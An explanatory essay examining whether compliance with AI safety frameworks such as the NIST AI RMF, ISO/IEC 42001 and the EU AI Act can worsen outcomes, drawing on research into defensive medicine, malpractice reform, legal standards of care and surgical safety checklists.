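# When compliance with AI safety frameworks makes real outcomes worse

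## What do AI safety frameworks ask for, and how could following one do harm?

An AI safety framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all written them. Organisations use them to decide which AI systems to build or buy, what tests to run beforehand, and who is responsible when a system fails. People usually expect an organisation that follows a framework to do less harm than one that does not.

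That expectation may be right in most cases, but safety rules in older fields have sometimes had other effects. Doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that their patients do not need, and a factory can keep perfect safety records while its machines stay dangerous. Something similar could happen with AI, depending on what a framework demands, how people respond, and what they would have done without it.

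### Four kinds of framework

Government guidance is advice that no law requires anyone to follow. A prominent example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. Mapping means working out where a system will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means ranking them and acting on them. Governing applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three apply to particular systems at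 particular stages.

Version 1.0 of the framework is current in December 2026, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That could change the passages on fairness but has no obvious bearing on the four functions. NIST has also published a companion document on generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure (April 2026). Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is introducing the term "super intelligence" in its communications, but the framework keeps its old name for now.

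A certifiable standard goes further than guidance because an outside auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023, and the first edition remains current. It covers how an organisation is run "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023). An organisation that adopts the standard must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and decide how to treat them, assess the effects of its systems on individuals and societies, audit itself, and have its top managers review the findings. It must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one. The European standards body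 CEN approved the text unchanged in March 2026, as the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023) records, and gave national bodies until September 2026 to adopt it.

The third kind of framework is binding law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. A provider must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and give users adequate information. The system must allow human oversight and have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

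Those duties do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, according to a briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for the detailed technical standards. The European Commission had described such standards as voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", which suggests how guidance can gain legal force without becoming law. Because of the postponement, nobody can yet measure how compulsory compliance with the high-risk rules affects people, so any answer has to draw on voluntary frameworks,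 narrower AI laws and older fields such as medicine.

The remaining kind is the safety framework that a frontier developer writes for itself. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. In the first version, the company committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model crossed a stated threshold, Anthropic would need stronger security and tighter limits on use before going further, and it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. These frameworks deal with rare and very large harms, whereas NIST and ISO cover everything from a biased hiring tool to a faulty chatbot. Because the company writes its own rules, it can also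 loosen them.

### Procedures, properties and outcomes

These documents contain three kinds of requirements. Procedural requirements concern what people in the organisation do, such as carrying out a risk assessment, keeping a log or holding a review. For example, in the *Measure* chapter of the playbook that accompanies its framework, NIST asks organisations to document any risk that they will not or cannot measure. Property requirements concern the system, which should withstand tampering, give reasons for its outputs, or let a person overrule it. Outcome requirements concern what happens to people. An example would be a limit on the share of eligible applicants whom a benefits system wrongly turns away.

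The frameworks contain few requirements about outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 consists almost entirely of procedures, and the NIST framework and the AI Act combine procedures with properties. The NIST framework comes closest to an outcome in its definition of "safe", which is that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The AI Act requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be acceptable, but the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

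Requirements about outcomes are scarce for practical reasons. An auditor can read a log in an afternoon and an engineer can test a property in a laboratory, but outcomes may take years to appear and depend on how customers use the system. Frameworks therefore use procedures and properties as proxies for outcomes, and meeting the proxy may not produce the outcome. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for this by defining conformity and effectiveness separately. Conformity is the fulfilment of a requirement, while effectiveness is the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and gets the planned results. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The standard also requires organisations to monitor results and correct failures, which should narrow the gap between conformity and effectiveness, but a firm could still conform on paper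 and achieve little.

A recent change to the AI Act moved one of its requirements away from a result, a competent workforce, and towards an effort. The Act used to require organisations to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development. White & Case note that businesses now run less risk if an individual lacks the knowledge. An organisation can prove it made an effort more easily than it can prove its staff are competent, but proof of effort is weaker evidence that anyone learned anything.

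Properties raise a different difficulty, because a system may be unable to have all of them in full. The framework's chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it was built for, and keeps doing it
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
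- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy: it protects personal information
- fairness: its makers and users keep harmful bias in check

NIST acknowledges that these characteristics can conflict. An organisation may have to choose between a system that predicts more accurately and one whose outputs people can interpret. Interpretability can also conflict with privacy. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can in turn affect decisions about fairness. Accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another" too. Robustness here means maintaining performance across varied circumstances, which is broader than adversarial robustness, the ability to keep giving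 correct outputs when someone deliberately alters the input.

NIST offers little advice on how to choose between trade-offs, beyond deciding openly and with good reasons. It writes that analyses of trade-offs "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff", because the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting. It also accepts that all seven characteristics will rarely apply at once. But in the same chapter it states that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and a cautious compliance officer could take that as a reason to raise whichever score is lowest, even if other characteristics get worse.

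The AI Act leaves less room. Article 9, in the European Commission's published text, obliges providers to consider how the requirements interact and to seek "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures". This appears to give a provider some freedom over how to meet each requirement, but not to let it skip one such as human oversight, even if oversight would make a particular system's decisions worse.

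A defender of the NIST framework could fairly argue that an organisation is at fault if it gives up life-saving accuracy for a readable model, because it has ignored NIST's advice to weigh one against the other. The errors harm people just as much whoever is at fault, but the remedy depends on why the organisation made that choice. Clearer guidance and better training might be enough if organisations are misreading sound guidance, but clearer guidance would probably not help much if customers, auditors or courts reward them for ticking off all seven characteristics.

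### What counts as a worse outcome

Listing the bad things that happen under a requirement cannot show that it does harm, since many of them would have happened anyway. The question is a comparison:

change in harm = expected harm with the requirement − expected harm without it

A positive result means that the requirement makes people worse off. "Harm" has to include both the injuries an AI system causes and those a useful system would have prevented if people had been able to use it. The second kind is easy to forget because people who lose access to a system rarely know they have lost anything. NIST's *Manage*, also a chapter of the playbook, describes weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice before deciding whether the system is the right solution. The comparison above applies the same weighing to the requirement.

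An invented example shows why access matters. Suppose that 100 hospitals use an AI tool to read scans. Each year it finds 50 cancers that doctors would have missed, and its mistakes injure 10 patients. A new requirement halves the rate of injury wherever the tool stays in use, but 20 hospitals find compliance too expensive and drop it. Injuries fall from 10 to 4 a year, but 10 more cancers are missed. If a missed cancer counts the same as an injury, patients are worse off by 4 cases a year, although a regulator who tracked only the tool's mistakes would see a clear success. If only 10 hospitals had dropped the tool, injuries would have fallen by 5.5 and missed cancers risen by 5, leaving patients slightly better off.

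The word "without" also needs care, because many firms would test their systems even if the requirement didn't exist, for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers, and other laws would still apply. If a firm would have run the same tests anyway, their benefits and costs are not effects of the requirement. "Expected" matters most for the frontier developers' frameworks. A safeguard against a catastrophe with a one per cent chance of happening may be worth a great deal, even though it will look useless in 99 cases out of 100.

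This comparison separates three results that critics of regulation often conflate. Compliance is wasteful when people do extra work that makes nobody safer, such as when a firm runs another round of tests and learns nothing useful. Compliance has no effect when the records change but the work does not. This is box-ticking, which scholars also call symbolic compliance, and it may cost very little. In both cases, the amount of harm stays about the same. Compliance is harmful only when it increases the amount of harm, and evidence that a rule is expensive, or that firms ignore its spirit, is not enough to show that.

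However, wasted effort does harm if the same people would otherwise have been fixing something dangerous. Box-ticking is also harmful if somebody relies on the empty record it produces.

### Five routes from compliance to harm

Following a framework could leave people worse off in at least five ways. All five are plausible hypotheses, and only evidence can show whether each harm occurs, how often, and whether the requirement's benefits outweigh it. In most cases, the same requirement could also help. For example, documentation that takes up an engineer's week may also reveal a hazard.

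People may turn to defensive practice, acting to protect themselves from blame rather than to help the person they serve. "Positive" defensive practice means adding needless steps, such as a second review of every output from a system that seldom errs. "Negative" defensive practice means avoiding something risky but useful. For example, a hospital might turn down a good diagnostic tool because it could be sued for the tool's mistakes but not for the diagnoses its doctors miss without the tool.

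Compliance may draw effort away from real hazards. NIST asks organisations to deal most urgently with risks of serious injury or death, but the engineers who could investigate those risks may also have to complete the paperwork for all the other risks. This problem depends on safety staff being scarce, so a firm that hires more of them in response to a requirement would avoid it.

A certificate or finished assessment can create false assurance by leading buyers, managers or regulators to believe a system is safer than it is. They may then check it less carefully, or use it where mistakes do more harm. Requiring the certificate or assessment can therefore do harm even if the system itself doesn't change.

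Meeting a framework's requirement may make a system less accurate. A developer who must supply a model that people can understand might replace a complex model with a simpler one that makes more mistakes, and training a system to resist deliberate tampering might make it worse at ordinary cases. NIST acknowledges that such conflicts exist, but that does not establish how large they are in practice or whether better engineering can remove them.

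Finally, following a framework can do harm by making firms reluctant to look for problems or report them. Once engineers have written down a hazard, a court or regulator can ask why the firm did not fix it, so a duty to record risks gives managers a motive to skip tests that would find them. Recorded incidents could then fall while real ones held steady or rose, and anyone judging the framework by incident reports would conclude that it was working.

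## What does the evidence on defensive medicine show?

Most of what researchers know about defensive practice comes from medicine, where doctors have long faced negligence claims and hospitals keep records of each patient's treatment. Researchers can use those records to compare treatment and outcomes when patients can sue and when they cannot.

### The claim and the limits of insurance

In the United States, a patient who accuses a doctor of malpractice must prove four things: the doctor had a duty to treat the patient, the doctor breached that duty by falling short of professional standards, the breach caused an injury, and the injury led to losses that a court can remedy (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*). To decide whether there was a breach, the court compares what the doctor did with the standard of care, the level of care it expects.

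Malpractice claims are common but only loosely related to negligence. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite data from 2016 to 2022 showing that 31 per cent of US physicians had been sued at some point in their careers, and more than 70 per cent of those suits ended without a payment, so doctors cannot count on good care to prevent a lawsuit. *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) cites older research in which fewer than 2 per cent of patients harmed by negligent care made a claim.

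Nearly all doctors carry malpractice insurance, so few pay damages themselves. Insurers have traditionally not raised a doctor's premium because of that doctor's own claims, and hospitals usually pay the premiums of the doctors who work there. If money were the only concern, a lawsuit should hardly affect how an insured doctor treats patients. But a claim also typically takes up three to five working days, and it can damage a doctor's reputation and cause anxiety. In the Florida records that Carroll and colleagues studied, claims took more than two years on average to resolve after being reported to the insurer.

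Doctors who want to avoid all this can turn to either kind of defensive practice, which researchers call defensive medicine. The positive kind, such as ordering a needless scan, mostly wastes money, although it can lengthen the queue for patients who need the scanner. The negative kind, such as refusing a high-risk patient, can leave sick people without treatment.

Many doctors admit to practising defensive medicine. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* (Nahed, Babu and colleagues, 2012), a survey of US neurosurgeons, 72 per cent said they ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes, 67 per cent said the same of laboratory tests and 66 per cent of consulting other physicians. These are doctors' own accounts of their motives, and they don't show how many tests doctors would drop if the threat of lawsuits went away. Doctors also stand to gain from laws that make lawsuits harder,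 which may bias their answers.

Better evidence comes from changes in the law. These can alter the amount of liability, meaning how likely a claim is and how much it costs the doctor, or the standard of care, meaning what the court expects the doctor to have done. A legislature can change either without the other, for example by capping damages and leaving the standard alone. Frakes, in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (2015), complained that researchers had long written about malpractice "pressure" without asking "Pressure to do what?" Most studies concern the amount of liability, because US states have changed it far more often than the standard.

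### Military patients who could not sue

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US Military Health System, where some patients could sue over their care and similar patients could not. The system insures service members, their families and retirees. During the study period, 2003 to 2013, federal law barred active-duty patients from suing over care at military hospitals. They could sue over care at civilian hospitals, and family members and retirees could sue over care at either.

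| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Family member or retiree | Could sue | Could sue |

Comparing the two kinds of hospital directly would not isolate the effect of immunity, since military hospitals may treat everybody differently. Frakes and Gruber therefore took the difference between military and civilian hospitals for active-duty patients, and subtracted the same difference for patients who could always sue:

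effect of immunity = (military − civilian, active-duty patients) − (military − civilian, other patients)

Suppose, with invented figures, that treating an active-duty patient costs $9,000 at a military hospital and $10,000 at a civilian one, while treating any other patient costs $9,500 and $10,000. Military hospitals are then $1,000 cheaper for active-duty patients and $500 cheaper for the others, who can sue. Immunity accounts for the $500 difference between those savings, or 5 per cent of the civilian cost.

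This calculation would mislead if, say, active-duty patients with simple problems tended to choose military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used closures of military hospitals (their online appendix lists 15), which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. A closure made people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital 23 per cent less likely to receive inpatient care at any military hospital. After closures, treatment intensity for active-duty patients in the affected areas rose by 3 to 4 per cent relative to other patients.

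Both approaches produced an estimate that immunity reduces inpatient spending by about 5 per cent. The largest change was in diagnostic testing, which was 22 per cent lower for patients who could not sue, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of the study.

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm, in deaths, unplanned readmissions or patient safety incidents, to the patients who received less care. The NBER summary calls these results "not dispositive", and the appendix helps to explain why. Only 0.47 per cent of admissions ended in death within 90 days. If immunity had raised that rate by a tenth, there would have been about one extra death in every 2,100 admissions, which is hard to detect even in a data set of 2.45 million. The study is good evidence that doctors could have done less without causing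 widespread harm, but weaker evidence that none of the missing tests would have helped anyone.

The 5 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere either, because service members are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary. Most American doctors have had a financial reason to order more care. Frakes argues that liability therefore has little further effect on how much care they order, because they already give the extra test to nearly everyone who might need it. In support, he found that spending responded more to liability where doctors had weaker financial incentives to overtreat. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits probably changes the behaviour of salaried military doctors more than that of doctors who charge for each service.

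### Doctors after an accusation

Whereas immunity removes the threat of lawsuits, Carroll and colleagues studied doctors who had just learned of a claim against them. They linked malpractice reports about emergency doctors in Florida to the records of every emergency patient in the state, and compared the accused doctors with similar doctors who had not been accused. After an allegation, doctors handled 9 per cent fewer patients and spent 5 per cent more on each one. They ordered more laboratory tests and scans, and became more likely to leave the hospital where the alleged mistake had happened.

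Doctors accused of malpractice treated all kinds of patients more intensively afterward, and did so to a similar degree whether the claim ended in a large payment or came to nothing. If the accusation had improved care by teaching the doctor something, a doctor accused of mishandling a pregnancy should have become more careful with pregnant patients in particular. The added care also included kinds that other researchers had classed as low in value, as one would expect of defensive medicine. Carroll and colleagues do not call this proof of defensive medicine, because they could not judge the value of every added test.

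The drop in patient numbers may not have left anyone untreated, because other doctors in the same emergency departments could see those patients. The researchers roughly estimate that all the allegations together raised emergency department spending by about 1 per cent.

Turning patients away is more serious, and there is evidence of it from China. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) linked health insurance claims in one city to records of malpractice lawsuits. After a lawsuit, doctors rejected high-risk patients, performed fewer operations, and ordered more diagnostic tests and more traditional Chinese medicine. Patients' outcomes did not improve. These changes spread to departments the lawsuit had not named, and faded within ten weeks.

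Fang and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to fear. Doctors reacted in much the same way whether their hospital won or lost the case, and they reacted far more strongly when someone violently assaulted a colleague, which created no legal liability for them. Kim and Li (2024) also studied lawsuits against Chinese hospitals and found that a smaller share of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans revealed a problem afterwards. The share fell because doctors ordered additional scans that found nothing, which suggests that they were scanning people who were less likely to be ill. Both studies found more testing after a lawsuit, but in Kim and Li's data, unlike Fang and colleagues', hospitals that lost in court increased their testing more than those that won.

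The Chinese study is the clearest example here of negative defensive medicine. It establishes that doctors gave up one kind of care and added another, with no measurable benefit to patients. It does not establish that the rejected patients were harmed. Some may have found treatment at another hospital, and some may have been better off without a risky operation. A small group of very sick patients may also have done worse while average outcomes stayed flat.

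### Caps on damages

Since the 1970s, many US states have tried to reduce defensive medicine by limiting what patients can win in malpractice suits. Researchers have most often studied caps on noneconomic damages, which limit payments for pain and suffering but not for medical bills or lost wages. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on caps and other reforms. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported their work with a grant, and hospitals benefit when liability falls. The review states that its views are its authors' alone, and it lists the results study by study, including those that count against weaker liability, so readers can check the tallies.

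The reviewers give most weight to studies that follow states over time and compare those that changed their laws with those that did not. In these studies, caps and general reform packages usually reduced doctors' malpractice risk. Ten results showed a decrease, three showed no effect and none showed an increase. Caps also reduced some kinds of treatment, including heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions, and in some places increased the supply of doctors. The reviewers conclude that caps reduced overall use of health care and spending on it without worsening patients' outcomes.

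Studies of diagnostic tests conflict, though. Unnecessary testing is the best-known form of defensive medicine, so it should fall when liability falls. One study found that damage caps reduced orders for X-rays and similar images at doctors' offices. Another found that caps increased spending on imaging among patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Others found no effect in particular states.

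In obstetrics, the review lists ten findings that reforms reduced intensive procedures such as caesarean sections, ten that they increased them, and 30 that they had no detectable effect. Some of the conflict may come from combining high-risk and lower-risk pregnancies. A caesarean is often the right choice in a high-risk pregnancy, so its use there is weak evidence of defensive medicine. Two studies that analysed lower-risk pregnancies separately found that caps reduced caesareans.

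Carroll and colleagues offer a likely reason why total immunity cut testing by 22 per cent when caps have no consistent effect. Caps mainly reduce the sum that an insurer pays after a successful claim, and there is weaker evidence that they reduce the number of claims. A doctor who is sued still loses time and worries about the outcome. Many doctors may also not notice the reform. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes doctors' understanding of the law as incomplete and unresponsive to real differences in their liability risk.

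This may also explain why estimates of the total waste vary so widely. Frakes reports that in 2009 the US Congressional Budget Office expected a national package of caps and related reforms to save only 0.3 per cent of medical costs by reducing defensive medicine. A few months later, a congressman suggested that defensive medicine accounted for as much as 26 per cent of health spending. The low figure is the expected saving from the reforms, which could be much less than the full cost of defensive medicine. The military and Florida results do not come close to supporting the high figure.

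Some researchers have found that patients fared worse when liability fell. According to the review, Currie and MacLeod (2008) found that caps on noneconomic damages led to more childbirth complications and more caesareans. Cotet (2012) found that caps reduced surgery, hospital admissions and outpatient visits, but that deaths from medical and surgical complications rose. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found higher rates of preventable adverse events in hospitals after states adopted caps, but detected no change in deaths after hospital treatment.

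These three studies suggest that the threat of a lawsuit prevents some careless mistakes, but each depends on a limited number of legal changes. Zabinski and Black compared five states that adopted caps in the 2000s with states that did not, and anything else that changed in those five states at about the same time could distort the result. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, make a similar criticism of Currie and MacLeod, whose data began after most states had adopted caps. Using records going back to 1979, Frakes and Jena found that caps had almost no effect on the quality of care.

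A finding of "almost no effect" does not rule out harm. At one end of the estimate's range of uncertainty, the absence of a cap was associated with a 2 per cent fall in hospital deaths from a group of serious conditions such as heart attacks and strokes. About 8 per cent of those patients died, so a 2 per cent fall would save between one and two lives per thousand patients. Across a country, even that small effect would save many lives. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn more generally that a null result may mean either that a law did nothing or that the data were too noisy to reveal its effect.

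An earlier review, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), examined whether greater liability improves care. It reached a similar conclusion, as most of the studies it covered found no link. Among 12 studies of measures such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in some of their analyses. According to the *JAMA* editorial, the review may have been biased towards finding no link because it pooled subtle legal reforms with quite different measures of liability, such as claims and premiums.

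These studies allow a rough test of whether defensive medicine injures people or only wastes money. If it injured many patients, patients' health should improve when a state weakens liability, but it seldom has. Among the stronger studies of caps outside obstetrics, the 2026 review reports two results in which outcomes improved, four with no detectable change and two in which outcomes got worse. Both improvements were in deaths from accidents other than road accidents, and they might reflect a larger supply of doctors more than a change in how doctors treated patients.

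There is therefore fairly good evidence of waste, at least in some kinds of care, but little evidence that the extra care harmed patients on balance. The waste still matters because the money could have bought something useful. But abolishing liability to get rid of it would take compensation away from patients injured by doctors, a loss that most of these studies leave out. Courtemanche and Garuccio make this point and say that few people would consider complete abolition the best policy.

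### Changing what the law asks for

Frakes and Jena attribute the weak effect of caps to how courts set the standard of care. In malpractice cases, courts have generally asked whether the doctor did what other doctors usually do. The profession therefore sets its own standard, and a doctor who follows common practice should be safe from liability whether damages are high or low.

In their model of a doctor's decision, patients range in severity, s, from 0 for the healthiest to 1 for the sickest, with equal numbers at every level. A precaution costs the doctor C and benefits the patient by B(s), which grows with severity. Doctors underestimate this benefit as B\*(s). They take the precaution only when B\*(s) is greater than C, so some patients whom it would help don't get it.

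As an invented example, suppose C is 40, the true benefit is 100 × s and the benefit that doctors perceive is 50 × s. The precaution is worth taking for every patient with s above 0.4, which is 60 per cent of them, but doctors take it only when s is above 0.8, which is 20 per cent. A court that defers to custom will adopt 0.8 as the legal standard. Raising or lowering damages then changes little. A nervous doctor might treat a few patients just below 0.8 in case the court misjudges what is customary, and a cap on damages would make this less likely. In the model, that extra caution helps patients because doctors were doing too little.

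Now suppose the court adopts 0.4 as the standard. For a patient at 0.6, the doctor thinks the precaution is worth 30 and knows it costs 40, so taking it looks like a loss of 10. But leaving it out now means paying damages of 60, the benefit the patient missed. The doctor takes the precaution, and would still take it if a cap halved the damages to 30.

In the model, every patient who misses out collects damages, which is far from true. If only 2 per cent did, the expected payment would drop from 60 to about 1, and the doctor would have no financial reason to change. A new standard would then have to work in another way. Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors may simply learn from it that the precaution is worth more than they had thought. Fear of being accused, which had a marked effect in Florida and China, could also supply some of the missing incentive.

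American courts used to judge doctors by the customs of their own locality, but from the 1960s onwards most states switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, examined how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures. After a state switched, the gap between its rates and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. For example, if doctors in a state had been performing an operation on 30 patients in every thousand and the national figure was 20, the state's figure would have moved to between 25 and 27.

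That is a large response compared with any that caps have produced. Doctors who had done more or less than the national average moved toward it, but Frakes observed no associated change in patients' health. A legal standard can evidently make practice more uniform without making it better, since there is no particular reason for the average to be the best way to treat a patient.

Frakes and Jena then looked at more direct measures of quality, including deaths in hospital from selected conditions, admissions that good outpatient care would have prevented, injuries to mothers during childbirth and rates of cancer screening. About 14 states switched to a national standard during the years they studied. The new rule required more of doctors in states where quality had been below the national level and allowed them to do less in states where it had been above.

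Quality rose substantially where reforms raised the legal standard of care, and did not appear to fall where they lowered it. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) write more cautiously that quality "may improve" after reforms that raise the standard. The researchers found no evidence that the best performers got worse, as they should have if the gains were only poor performers drifting back towards the average. The result comes from few states and old data, so it needs support from other settings before anyone relies on it heavily.

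Other changes to the legal test have had much less effect. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it harder for emergency patients to prove malpractice by requiring gross negligence instead of ordinary negligence. Doctors there ordered about as many advanced scans as before, according to a 2014 study that the 2026 review covers. Charges per visit fell in Georgia but not in the other two states. The new standard only changed how badly doctors had to fail before they lost a case. Like a cap on damages, it included no new instructions about whom to scan.

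A more specific standard could reduce waste as well as raise quality. Frakes gives the example of heart patients who customarily receive bypass surgery although the best evidence suggests that the risks and costs outweigh the benefits. A surgeon who does not operate on these patients takes a legal risk because courts follow custom. A standard based on the evidence would shift that risk to surgeons who do operate.

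Defensive habits can also become part of the customary standard of care. Nahed and colleagues describe how neurosurgeons order MRI scans for back pain to protect themselves, until the scan becomes a normal part of the first examination. A surgeon who relies on a careful history and physical examination then falls below the customary standard, and has to order the scan as well. At that point, fear of liability has changed what surgeons are legally required to do, and weakening the penalty will not easily reverse this.

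### What carries over to AI

Some of this behaviour will probably recur with AI, because developers and the organisations that use their systems also face accusations that insurance cannot fully cover. A compliance officer who approves an AI system, or a doctor who relies on one, may add checks solely to protect their reputation. Judging by the evidence on doctors, capping what their employers could lose in court might not reassure them much. Researchers have begun using mock juries to study how jurors would judge doctors who use AI, but nobody has evidence on AI developers comparable to the military and Florida studies.

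AI companies and doctors face different incentives, however. American doctors have often earned more by ordering another test, whereas an AI company usually pays for its own. This should make companies less inclined than doctors to add needless checks, and perhaps more inclined to withdraw a risky product or never offer it. Withdrawal may also affect more people in AI, because a patient turned away by one surgeon may find another, but a company that withdraws a useful system withdraws it from everyone at once. Negative defensive practice could therefore do more damage in AI than it appears to have done in medicine. That is a reason to look for it, but the medical studies cannot show that it is happening.

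Studies of legal standards may be more useful than studies of penalties to anyone writing an AI safety framework. A framework defines careful work, and doctors responded more to that kind of instruction than to changes in the size of damages. A bad instruction could therefore be as influential as a good one. Where the national standard improved care, it required weaker performers to adopt practices that doctors elsewhere were already using with better results. Some requirements in AI frameworks may resemble this, such as requiring a careless firm to run tests that competent firms find useful. Requiring a property that no one has linked to better outcomes is closer to the 2013 finding, in which practice converged and health stayed the same.

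Custom is also much younger in AI. Medicine had generations of shared practice for courts to consult, while AI developers change their methods from one year to the next. A court that looks for the customary way to test an AI system may find little agreement and could turn to a written framework instead. The standard would then depend largely on what the framework's writers chose to include rather than on what developers usually do.

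The medical evidence is least useful for the rare and very large harms that frontier developers' own frameworks address. Its methods depend on counting injuries across thousands or millions of patients, so researchers can't use them to test a safeguard against a catastrophe that has never occurred.

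## When do safety rules improve safety, and when do they become box-ticking?

Malpractice law mostly requires doctors to take care and leaves the details to custom. Hospital regulators specify which steps staff should take, count how often each hospital takes them, and publish the scores or base payments on them. AI safety frameworks resemble these rules more than malpractice law, because they also call for particular steps and proof that someone took them. Researchers have studied several hospital rules long enough to see whether patients did better, and the results vary widely.

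### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams go through the 19 items of the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist in three phases. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges and needles at the end. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of patients, and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Within weeks, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme to introduce the checklist.

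Ontario made surgical safety checklists compulsory in September 2009 and began publishing each hospital's rate of use in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. It covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The brackets below give 95 per cent confidence intervals, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome became less common.

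| Outcome | Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Complications | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) |

Neither change was statistically significant, but for deaths the confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds to a 3 per cent rise. That range excludes anything like the near-halving in the pilot, but includes a smaller benefit. If the checklist caused the measured fall, it prevented about 64 deaths in those three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

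Urbach and colleagues found that blood clots in deep veins became more common and that the odds of a complication after day surgery more than doubled. However, they made many such comparisons, and a few would show differences by chance alone. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, studied nearly 29,000 operations on children and found complications in 4.08 per cent before the mandate and 4.12 per cent after it.

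Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on. The hospitals supplied these figures themselves, and a completed form doesn't show whether the team stopped to talk or a nurse ticked the boxes alone. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death there fell by 77 per cent among patients whose teams completed it, but not among the rest.

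Teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of bias probably explains much of the poor result among patients whose teams did not complete the list, so half-hearted use may not explain Ontario's result.

Some later results are more encouraging. In a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, does not list this among the significant improvements. According to the review, the trial's researchers excluded the 25.6 per cent of checklist-group operations where staff had not complied, which may reintroduce the bias in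 the Dutch figures. In a smaller Indian trial, deaths fell but the overall complication rate did not.

Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths fell by 36.6 per cent in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. This makes it less likely that the fall came from a general improvement in Scottish hospitals, but it doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

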